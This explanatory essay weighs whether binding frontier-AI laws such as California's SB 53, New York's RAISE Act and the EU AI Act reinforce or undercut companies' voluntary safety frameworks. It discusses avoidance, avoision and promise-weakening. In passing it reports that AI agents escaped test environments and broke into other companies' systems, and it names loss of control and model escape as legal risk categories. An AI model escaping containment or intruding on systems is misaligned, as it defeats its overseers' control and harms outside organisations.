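# Does binding regulation strengthen or weaken AI companies' voluntary safety work when companies can avoid it?

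## What companies promise, what the law requires, and how the two can meet

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the other companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models do a good deal of safety work that no law requires. They test models for dangerous abilities before release, build safeguards against misuse, protect their models from theft, publish findings and sometimes hold a model back. In recent years governments have added binding rules, which are legal duties backed by penalties. Companies can avoid some of these rules, lawfully or unlawfully, and observers disagree about how such rules affect voluntary safety work. Some expect even an imperfect law to support that work. Others expect the law to burden the companies that took safety seriously while their rivals avoid it. A third group would rather rely on agreements among the companies.

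### Promises

Voluntary safety work is any testing, safeguard, security measure, disclosure or restraint that a company takes on without a legal duty. Much of it depends on a document called a safety framework. A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) uses the framework to state which model abilities it would consider dangerous, how it tests for them, and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023.

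OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* shows how such a document works. The April 2025 edition tracks three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI systems to speed up AI research. It sets two danger levels for each field, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate the discovery and exploitation of serious software flaws. OpenAI then promises not to release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At "Critical", OpenAI also promises to have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises OpenAI's leadership, which decides. OpenAI chose the thresholds itself and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them.

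Companies have also made joint promises. In July 2023, seven of them told the White House that they would test models internally and externally before release, share information about risks, and protect model weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set in advance. The latest such pledge, the White House Accord of September 2026, is also voluntary.

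### The binding rules in December 2026

Three American states have passed laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models, but so far only California's is in force. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

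California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. This compute threshold counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning by the developer. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer", and most of the law's obligations apply to this group. The full text is available in AGORA's unofficial archive copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

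A large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company defines dangerous capability, uses outside assessors, secures unreleased weights and handles risks from models it uses only internally. The law defines the "catastrophic risk" that the framework addresses as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. With each new model, the company must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe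 what it removed and why.

A large frontier developer that breaks these duties, including the duty to follow its own framework, faces a penalty of at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Frontier developers below the revenue line have lighter duties and must issue a basic report on each model, report critical safety incidents promptly, and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so smaller ones don't face this fine for breaking their duties.

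New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act adopts most of this design. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act uses California's compute and revenue thresholds and covers the same ten subjects, but requires companies to describe their approach "in detail" (New York State Senate bill print, 2026). It also requires large developers to file a statement of ownership and contacts with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which may add reporting requirements later. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The original version allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for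 later ones, according to *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* from IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, and the amendment cut these maximums to a tenth.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify a yearly audit by an independent third party as the law's main novelty. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later.

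Lawyers disagree about the result. Levi and colleagues describe a growing patchwork of state laws, whereas Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a de facto national standard, since developers will offer their models in all three states anyway. The second description fits the laws' core duties better. The laws define a frontier model, a large developer and a catastrophic risk in almost the same words, and they differ mostly in deadlines, filings and audits.

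The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has a wider reach. Since 2 August 2025, companies that place new general-purpose models on the EU market have had to keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the models secure and evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, regardless of the company's revenue.

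In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, that explains how companies can meet these duties. Companies that sign the code can rely on it to show that they comply, while the rest have the same duties and must show compliance some other way. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties by demanding documents, evaluating models, requiring a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and imposing fines. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

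| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue threshold | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Highest penalty | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | $500 million for the main duties | 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | $500 million for the main duties | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | From 1 January 2027 |
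| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations | $500 million for the main duties | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | From 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10²⁵ operations (presumption) | None | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 |

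For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, or 0.005% of revenue. The European maximum for the same company is about $600 million, or 3%.

### One standard for all, or each firm's own

These laws mix two kinds of rule. The first sets one standard for everyone. California nearly enacted a strong version in 2024 with SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and would have banned the release of any model posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. These requirements would have applied regardless of what a company had already promised.

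The second kind holds each firm to what it wrote itself, and SB 53 is mostly of this kind. A legislative analysis from the California State Assembly notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. The act's findings state that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that some developers' reporting was still too patchy to protect the public. SB 53 requires companies to have a framework but lets them decide how strict it is, so much of its content remains voluntary safety work.

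This was deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out the law, describes a division of labour in which companies, which hold much of the expertise, design the safety practices and government bodies check the companies' claims. *Regulating the Frontier* (Bailey, 2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, defends mandated transparency as the right place to start because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. California may yet move toward common standards. On 18 November 2026, the state published non-binding recommendations for legislation that include safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

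The two kinds of rule give companies different reasons to act. Under a common standard, a firm gains nothing by promising less, because the legal minimum (the level of safety below which a firm can be punished) stays the same. A firm that doesn't want to meet the standard has to stay outside its scope, dispute how regulators measure it, or break it. A firm that already exceeds the standard mainly faces compliance costs, which are the extra money it spends to meet the rule and prove that it has.

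By contrast, a rule that holds a company to its own framework can penalize the developer that does more testing. Suppose one developer promises twenty specific tests before each release and completes nineteen, while another promises to "assess risks as appropriate" and runs three. The first has broken its framework and may owe a penalty, while the second may well have followed its own. A cautious lawyer would advise the first company to promise less next year, and SB 53 allows that if the company publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. But having to publish the change also discourages companies from weakening their promises, because employees, customers and journalists can see it. The maximum fine is $1 million, so a large developer could easily care more about the embarrassment than the money.

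Europe's system combines legal requirements with company promises. All providers above the threshold must evaluate their models and reduce systemic risk, but under the Code each signatory writes its own framework and states what level of risk it will accept. The Commission can then dispute whether the framework and the risk level are good enough.

### Avoidance, evasion and avoision

A company routes around a rule when it escapes the rule's burden without serving its purpose. A traffic rule illustrates several ways to do this. For years, Jakarta reserved some main roads at rush hour for cars carrying at least three people, in order to reduce traffic. A driver travelling alone could take another road, which is avoidance, or lawful escape from a rule. He could drive alone on the reserved road and hope the police didn't notice, which is evasion, or unlawful escape. Or he could pay strangers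 waiting at the roadside to ride along, as many drivers did, which met the three-person requirement without reducing the number of cars on the road. This is called "avoision", a blend of the other two words, and it means following the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose.

An AI developer that keeps its training runs just under 10²⁶ operations avoids SB 53, while one that conceals a reportable incident evades it. Publishing a framework that touches on all ten required subjects but commits the company to nothing would be avoision. It would also be symbolic compliance, which means adopting the documents or offices a rule requires without changing the practice behind them. SB 53 penalises failure to publish a "compliant document", so whether an empty framework exploits the law's wording or breaches the law depends on how strictly the Attorney General and the courts interpret that phrase.

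### When a rule strengthens voluntary work

"Strengthen" and "weaken" can each mean several things, and a single law may do both at once. Four tests make the words measurable.

One is safety at the most careful firms, meaning whether the rule improves or worsens their testing and model security, and whether it leads them to hold back risky releases more or less often. Another is safety at the least careful firms. This needs separate treatment because the state laws concern harm from a single incident, and one badly guarded model could cause such an incident even if the rest of the industry behaves well.

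The third test is how much companies do beyond the legal minimum. This is easy to misread, because when a law requires something a company already does, the company's voluntary effort appears to shrink even though its work hasn't changed. The useful evidence is about work the law still leaves optional. For example, a rule has crowded out voluntary effort if a company stops giving outside researchers early access to its models, which no law requires, because it now has to pay for a compliance department. The last test is how long companies keep their promises under pressure, such as when a rival releases a stronger model or when keeping a promise would delay a profitable product.

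The tests can give opposite results. Suppose a careful company's safety effort is 10 on some agreed scale, a careless company's is 2, and a law sets the minimum at 5. If the careless company rises to 5 and the careful one drops to 7, the average is still 6. The public is safer if most of the danger came from the careless company, but may be worse off if the careful company also builds by far the most powerful models. A rule backfires when it leaves overall safety lower than it would have been without the rule. Nobody can observe what would have happened without it, and comparing the years before and after a law is a poor substitute, because models grow more capable every year and companies would have changed their testing anyway.

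## The view that binding rules strengthen voluntary safety work

Some of the strongest support for binding rules comes from companies that would have to obey them. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 three weeks before Governor Newsom signed it. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025) reports that it was the first large AI company to endorse the bill. In September 2026 OpenAI, which had long resisted regulation, asked Congress for mandatory national rules. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* quotes OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, who wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments".

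These supporters think law would protect voluntary safety work, and they don't want law to replace it. Between them they give four reasons. Each depends on its own assumption, so one could be wrong even if the others are right.

### A common minimum makes care less costly

Careful testing takes time, and a company that does it alone may lose ground to rivals. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, describes this as a prisoner's dilemma in which all the companies would be better off if all were careful, but each gains by cutting corners. Companies that neglect safety move faster, spend less and may win customers, so the others cut back on it too, including some that would rather not.

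A law that demands the same work from everyone removes part of that disadvantage. For example, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). It wanted to protect its model weights better and to improve alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. A rival with equally weak security could keep training and gain that time. If the law required a certain level of security before training, the rival would have to stop too, so Anthropic would lose much less by waiting.

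Anthropic (2025) made this argument when it endorsed SB 53. It wrote that without the law, companies could face "growing incentives to dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, and that the law would create a "level playing field" by making disclosure compulsory.

The argument assumes that fear of rivals stops careful companies from doing more. Anthropic's recent proposals on waiting periods fit that assumption. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to impose a waiting period before a much more capable model can help to develop its successors. He suggests 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Anthropic plans to try a waiting period of only 14 days on its own, less than a quarter of the shortest period he suggests for a law that would also bind its rivals. Fear of competition would explain the gap, but so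 would the low risk to a company of proposing a long wait that Congress may never enact.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a reason to think that a company that is careful alone loses less than the prisoner's dilemma implies. He describes a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is an interested party, and the effect is probably stronger for visible practices that are easy to adopt than for a six-week delay. Still, if being careful attracts staff and customers, companies will keep some of their safety practices under competition, even without a law.

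### A promise with a penalty behind it

A voluntary promise lasts only as long as the company wants to keep it. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a military project, Google said it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. In 2025 it dropped the pledge, citing competition and geopolitics. Wildeford accepts that the change may have been justified, but he is troubled that a company can withdraw a promise whenever it likes and may face no consequences.

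SB 53 penalises companies for breaking such promises. On 19 December 2025 Anthropic became the first major AI company to publish its plan for complying with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan explained how Anthropic assesses risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control of a model, and how it would respond to an incident. Anthropic says the law formalises practices that it and many other developers already followed. A company's tests may therefore have stayed the same when the law took effect on 1 January 2026, but the state's Attorney General could now sue if the company skipped one.

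A law that holds companies to their voluntary promises works only if companies lose more by breaking a promise than by keeping it. California's legislators weakened that incentive before they passed the bill. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly analysis, and exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. Another amendment has companies send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments for internally used models, instead of making those assessments public. Because a company may still rewrite its framework, the law does more to stop companies from quietly ignoring a promise than from openly dropping one.

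Courts can also give voluntary practices legal force. Wildeford draws on the legal researchers Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who argue that people harmed by a carelessly developed AI system may already be able to sue its developer. Courts often judge whether a developer took reasonable care by looking at what similar companies do. Once most developers run a certain test, a company that skips it may struggle to defend itself, even if it never promised to run it. Careful companies' voluntary work would then raise the legal standard for careless ones, although a court can apply that standard only after someone has been harmed.

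### The prospect of law

The prospect of legislation may support voluntary safety work. A company that makes a public pledge knows that breaking it could provoke public anger and then stricter legislation, so it has a reason to keep the pledge. Wildeford calls this an implicit threat and adds that it works only if governments and the public pay attention. Companies also have to believe that the government will act.

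Recent American history gives them reasons for doubt. Ben Buchanan, a Johns Hopkins professor who helped write the White House pledge of 2023, told the journalist David Sanger (2026) that the people who wrote it knew pledges alone "would not be enough", and that President Biden therefore followed them with an executive order. President Trump overrode the order after he took office, and in September 2026 he settled for a new voluntary accord. Buchanan, who has consulted for Anthropic, thinks the federal government will have to act again. A company could conclude from these events that the threat of binding rules disappears whenever the government changes.

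The threat of binding rules has grown since the elections of November 2026, which gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But a new law would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Steven Cohen, a Columbia University professor, who expects the Trump administration to veto anything Congress enacts.

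It is hard to tell how much the threat of binding rules has changed what companies do. In the September accord, AI companies promised to let outside experts work inside them, with the power to blow the whistle. They may have promised this because members of Congress were discussing binding rules, or because AI agents had escaped from their test environments that summer and broken into other companies' systems.

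### Practices that harden into law

Legislators rarely know in advance which safety rules will work, but they can copy voluntary practices. Wildeford uses aviation as his model. Early airlines adopted safety practices and technical standards through industry associations, and these later became the basis for the rules of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). He expects AI to follow the same path. Individual companies write their own policies, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy. Governments and companies then agree on broad goals, as they did at the White House and in Seoul. As companies learn how to meet those goals, the methods that work become normal industry practice. If some companies still ignore these methods, or if the methods prove too weak, legislators make them compulsory and may add other requirements.

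He cites the National Environmental Policy Act, an American law, as a warning about skipping these steps. Its reviews can take more than four years and have delayed clean energy projects that environmentalists want. A trial run among willing companies could reveal such problems before a law imposes them on everyone.

Wildeford's summary simplifies the history of aviation. Congress required federal licences for pilots and certificates for aircraft in 1926, when American passenger airlines barely existed, and created the FAA more than thirty years later. So airlines developed much of their voluntary practice alongside binding rules, which suggests that legislators need not wait for an industry to finish experimenting.

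AI companies are now moving through Wildeford's stages very quickly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in September to giving outside evaluators lasting access to the company, similar to what employees have. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic follows its own safety practices and report incidents. He pointed to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The White House Accord took up a similar idea that month, and by the end of November Amodei was asking Congress to make it compulsory. Anthropic has started working with such evaluators, but the experiment is less than three months old, so legislators can't yet learn much from it.

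Wildeford acknowledges that time is the weak point of this argument. Aviation had decades to develop its standards, while AI systems often go from random guessing to superhuman performance on a task in two or three years. Other industries could also learn from their disasters. The 1911 collapse of the Austin Dam killed 78 people and led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law. An AI catastrophe could be far larger and might leave no chance to improve the rules afterwards. He concludes that governments may have to act earlier than they normally would and accept a greater risk of writing bad rules.

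### What the supporters ask for

Supporters of binding rules disagree about how much the law should require. SB 53 requires little beyond disclosure, since the legislature had identified a lack of disclosure as the problem in the bill's findings. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it welcomed the absence of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in the vetoed SB 1047.

By June 2026 Anthropic's leadership wanted regulation to go beyond disclosure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that disclosure had been the right place to start because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and detailed rules might have missed the worst of them. He thought that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that revealed serious cybersecurity risks, had settled whether the dangers were real. He now wanted the government to regulate powerful models somewhat like aircraft. Qualified outsiders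 would test each model for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block or reverse a release that posed an unacceptable risk.

OpenAI made a similar request in September. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company wanted common testing standards, independent assessments, security requirements, compulsory incident reports and evaluations that a model must pass before release. Companies would still set voluntary standards among themselves to supplement government oversight. OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, some of which it had previously lobbied against. At least one of them, SB 813, requires little of developers. It directs the state to set criteria for approving independent evaluators but doesn't oblige anyone to hire them, according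 to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026).

Others want the law to limit how fast AI advances. In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately slowing progress. They left open when to use those tools. The AI Daily Brief called the request narrow and noted that individuals, not companies, had signed the letter. Amodei's November proposal goes further and would let the government block the training or use of a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its abilities. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would require companies to devote a minimum amount of computing power to safety research, and auditors would check that they did. Representative Greg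 Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go furthest, proposing a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI.

Another question is whether a federal law should replace state laws. Anthropic's June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would have let states regulate only matters outside the safety functions that a federal law covered. By November Amodei wanted a federal minimum that states could exceed. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July, also originally limited the states, barring them from adding new duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published a summary of a revised version that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

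Critics close to the White House suspect that the leading companies want rules that burden smaller rivals, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*.

### Whom the rule reaches, and where careful companies stop

The argument depends heavily on the law reaching careless companies. Amodei wrote in November that even if most developers behave safely, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. That is a good reason to bind every developer, but also a reason to worry about any law that a dangerous developer can avoid, because the public stays exposed while the companies that comply pay the costs.

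Supporters deliberately accept some gaps in coverage. Anthropic conceded in 2025 that SB 53's compute threshold might miss some powerful models, and OpenAI wants federal duties to cover only the few companies at the frontier. Such limits spare small firms a burden that most of them don't deserve, but they also exempt a careless developer that builds something dangerous below the threshold. American safety law may not reach Chinese developers at all, so Amodei pairs his proposals with measures to hold them back, including blocking chip exports to China and remote access to data centres from China.

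The case also assumes that careful companies will do more than the law requires, but its supporters' own argument about competition gives a reason to doubt this. A common legal minimum protects careful companies from less careful rivals only up to that level. A company that does more still spends money and time that its rivals save. If competition does push companies to cut safety work, it will push careful companies down towards the minimum, even as the law makes careless companies do more.

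Supporters can point to other pressures that might keep careful companies above the legal minimum. Recruits may still prefer these companies, and Congress could still pass something stricter. According to InfoCom, Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause even when they have met every requirement, so that compliance would not protect them from lawsuits. But these pressures already exist without a legal minimum, and a minimum could weaken them, because recruits, judges and legislators may ask less of a company that can say it complies with the law.

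## The view that avoidable rules weaken voluntary safety work

The law professor Julie Cohen wrote that "Power interprets regulation as damage, and routes around it", echoing a saying about the internet and censorship by John Gilmore, a founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025), a study of how companies might escape the EU AI Act, opens with Cohen's line as quoted by the security expert Bruce Schneier.

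Supporters of binding rules accept that some developers will escape. Critics reply that each escape also hurts the companies that comply, until those companies do less for safety than they would have done with no law at all. The argument has five premises:

1. A binding rule imposes compliance costs on the firms that comply.
2. Other firms can escape the rule for less than it costs to comply.
3. Customers and investors can't tell the firms that comply from the firms that escape.
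4. Money, talent and time therefore move to the firms that escape.
5. Careful firms respond by cutting their safety work back to the legal minimum.

Yew and colleagues cite estimates, relevant to premises 1 and 2, that complying with the EU Act may cost as much as €400,000 for some AI systems and add up to 17% to development costs. They reason that these costs tempt companies to get around the Act, while its largest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue for banned uses of AI, discourage open lawbreaking. A company under both pressures has a reason to look for avoision. But they had found little documented avoision of the Act by 2025, and they rely mostly on precedents from other fields.

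The fees also matter less to a frontier developer than to a small firm. For a company with €20 billion in annual revenue, €400,000 is 0.002% of that revenue. A 17% surcharge would matter far more, but the cost of documents and legal advice is unlikely to rise in proportion to the cost of training. Delays and demands on scarce staff are probably a greater burden for a frontier developer.

Premise 3, that outsiders can't see who complies, has better evidence. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of AI companies' safety frameworks and checked whether the companies' own accounts of each revision disclosed what had changed. For 64% of the material changes, the account didn't identify the change and its direction. For 30%, it didn't even mention the general kind of commitment involved. A language model did the first round of coding and no second person coded the changes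 independently, so the exact shares are uncertain. Officials may see little more than customers do. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), California has no systematic way to verify that companies follow their frameworks, and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

Critics have made three different arguments out of this material. Only the one about competition needs all five premises.

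### Careful companies fall behind

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of safety frameworks in 2023 and joined Anthropic in 2025. His *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) discussed promises to have a particular safeguard ready if a model gains a particular ability. He feared that neither pledges nor regulation would bind everyone, and that "incomplete enforcement could end up disadvantaging responsible actors" in a global race. He suggested that early pledges include an escape clause for cases where a developer that ignored such pledges came close to building stronger models. Readers on LessWrong returned to the passage in 2026 while arguing over whether Anthropic had ever promised to pause unconditionally. That year, Karnofsky wrote more bluntly in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause "as an opportunity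 rather than a warning".

Opponents of California's bills worried more about companies leaving. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said SB 1047 would "slow the pace of innovation" and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. Semafor's column on the much milder SB 53, *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, asks how far legislators can go before the state's biggest source of tax revenue "begins to flee". Meta, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz joined OpenAI in warning that any state law would overburden AI companies, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*.

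These complaints only partly support the argument. If the whole industry slows down or leaves California, the state loses business, but careful companies fall behind careless ones only if the careless ones find it easier to leave. OpenAI has since asked Congress for mandatory rules.

SB 53 is also a weak example of premise 1, that compliance is costly. If, as Anthropic says, the law mostly formalises what careful companies already did, it adds only the cost of reports, filings and lawyers. Premise 2, that companies can easily avoid the law, is doubtful for the largest ones. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. A careful company in this group competes mainly with others the law covers.

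An essay on Schneier on Security unintentionally gives a reason to doubt premise 4, that money and talent move to the firms that escape the rules. It argues that heavier regulation suits Anthropic's "posturing as the ethics- and compliance-focused AI vendor". The essay is hostile to Anthropic, but a company has little reason to cultivate that image unless it expects customers, recruits or officials to reward it. If they do, some of the money and talent may move towards the firm that complies. This objection doesn't undermine premise 3, because buyers who can't check a company's safety work can still pay for its reputation, and a reputation may cost less to maintain than the work.

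### Precise promises become a legal risk

SB 53 holds a large developer to its own framework, so a cautious lawyer may advise the developer to promise less. In this argument, the risk of a penalty is a compliance cost (premise 1) that leads careful firms to cut back (premise 5). The argument doesn't depend on what rivals do, so it would apply even if no company avoided the law.

Karnofsky comes close to stating this view, although he is writing about Anthropic's voluntary policy, not a law. The old policy implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't protect a sufficiently dangerous model. He reports "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements. He now favours fewer commitments whose consequences the company can't foresee. A legal penalty could add to the pressure he describes, with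 worse results than vague wording, because a company that fears the consequences of crossing its own thresholds has a reason not to find out whether a model has crossed them.

Anthropic adopted a new policy on 24 February 2026, eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the company dropped its commitment to pause and turned some demanding future safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, while keeping the safeguards it already had. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed the law, and says he mainly wanted to correct design flaws, so the law may not have prompted it.

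Anthropic's response to SB 53 itself fits the worry better. The company kept its compliance plan, the Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary and may go beyond the legal requirements or differ from them. Anthropic didn't give legal risk as the reason, but the separation would appeal to a cautious lawyer because it lets the company keep its more ambitious goals out of the document it wrote to satisfy the law. Companies may therefore keep making ambitious promises under the law, but the state may be unable to enforce them.

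Anthropic argues that the law stops companies from dropping disclosure under competitive pressure. This argument counts against premise 5, that careful firms will retreat to the minimum. But the law is better at ensuring that a framework exists than at protecting its content. Zhu found that 75% of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment, but didn't test whether any law had caused the changes.

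Karnofsky also has evidence that precise promises can help. He credits the old policy with making it much harder to "jailbreak" Anthropic's models, or trick them into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Many teams with other priorities had to cooperate, and the published goal gave them a reason to. He thinks such goals work when they are ambitious but achievable, and that unachievable ones distort a company's priorities and its assessment of risk. This is one employee's account of his own company. If he is right, legislators should worry more about enforcing promises a company can't keep than about enforcing precise ones.

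### Paperwork takes the place of safety work

The people who can explain a company's safeguards to a regulator are often the people who build them. Karnofsky worries that demanding policies divert safety-minded staff "from what should be their top priorities", and that people who find a requirement unreasonable will meet "its letter rather than its spirit". As an example, he says Anthropic's policy led it to concentrate on preventing the theft of model weights, especially by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. He fears it invested too little in many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

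Critics see the same danger in official rules as in that voluntary policy. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* examines several approaches to managing AI risk, including the EU AI Act and guidance for US federal agencies. It predicts "a proliferation of technocratic practices" that suit large technology companies and their technical experts but do too little to reduce harm.

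*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, discusses a related charge called "transparency washing", meaning disclosure that changes nothing of substance. It responds that public disclosure lets governments, journalists, campaigners and researchers jointly hold companies to account. This requires that outsiders can use what companies publish, and Anthropic's compliance framework shows one way that can fail. According to Zhu, the framework's list of changes describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the host site no longer offers the three earlier texts, so readers can't check the list. If every company publishes a similar-looking document whatever it does in practice, a disclosure law could even make premise 3 truer by making careless companies harder to spot.

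However, some paperwork is itself safety work, which counts against treating all compliance as a burden (premise 1). When Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in May 2025, it wrote a report explaining why it considered them sufficient. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, says that gathering the information helped the company see its weaknesses. Later, when colleagues considered changing a safeguard, they often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. A law that requires such reports could spread this habit, as long as the people who run the safeguards also write the reports. If a separate compliance department writes them, the company still spends the time and money but learns much less.

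### What follows from the premises

Even if all five premises are true, they don't show that having no rule would be best. A government can respond to a rule that is too easy to avoid by repealing it or by making it harder to avoid, and the premises give no reason to prefer either response.

Some people who accept much of this argument want stronger rules. Anthropic justified its looser policy partly by the danger of being the only company to slow down. Williams and Freund reply that, by this logic, Anthropic should push harder for strong regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that because SB 53 lacks verification, Congress should not settle for the same law.

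A critic who wants no rule must also show that governments can't make avoiding one expensive enough to deter companies, and that voluntary safety work would do better without the law. The critic's own premises make the second claim hard to believe. Without a law, a careless company can skip safety work without having to avoid a rule, customers still can't tell it from a careful company, and money and talent can still move to it. Karnofsky recognised this in 2024, when he called incomplete enforcement "a general issue with most ways of reducing AI risks". An avoidable rule makes competition harder for careful companies only if it costs them more than it costs the rivals that avoid it.

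Making the rules unavoidable would help a careful company that is losing ground to rivals, but it wouldn't stop lawyers from weakening the company's promises, and it might add paperwork. A common standard would deal with the weakened promises. Inspectors who test the safeguards as well as read the documents would make box-ticking less useful.

### Foreign and open-weight developers

Some critics go further and argue that every national rule is avoidable, because foreign developers can work beyond its reach and anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its weights). If they are right, making a rule stricter would only increase the burden on the companies that obey it.

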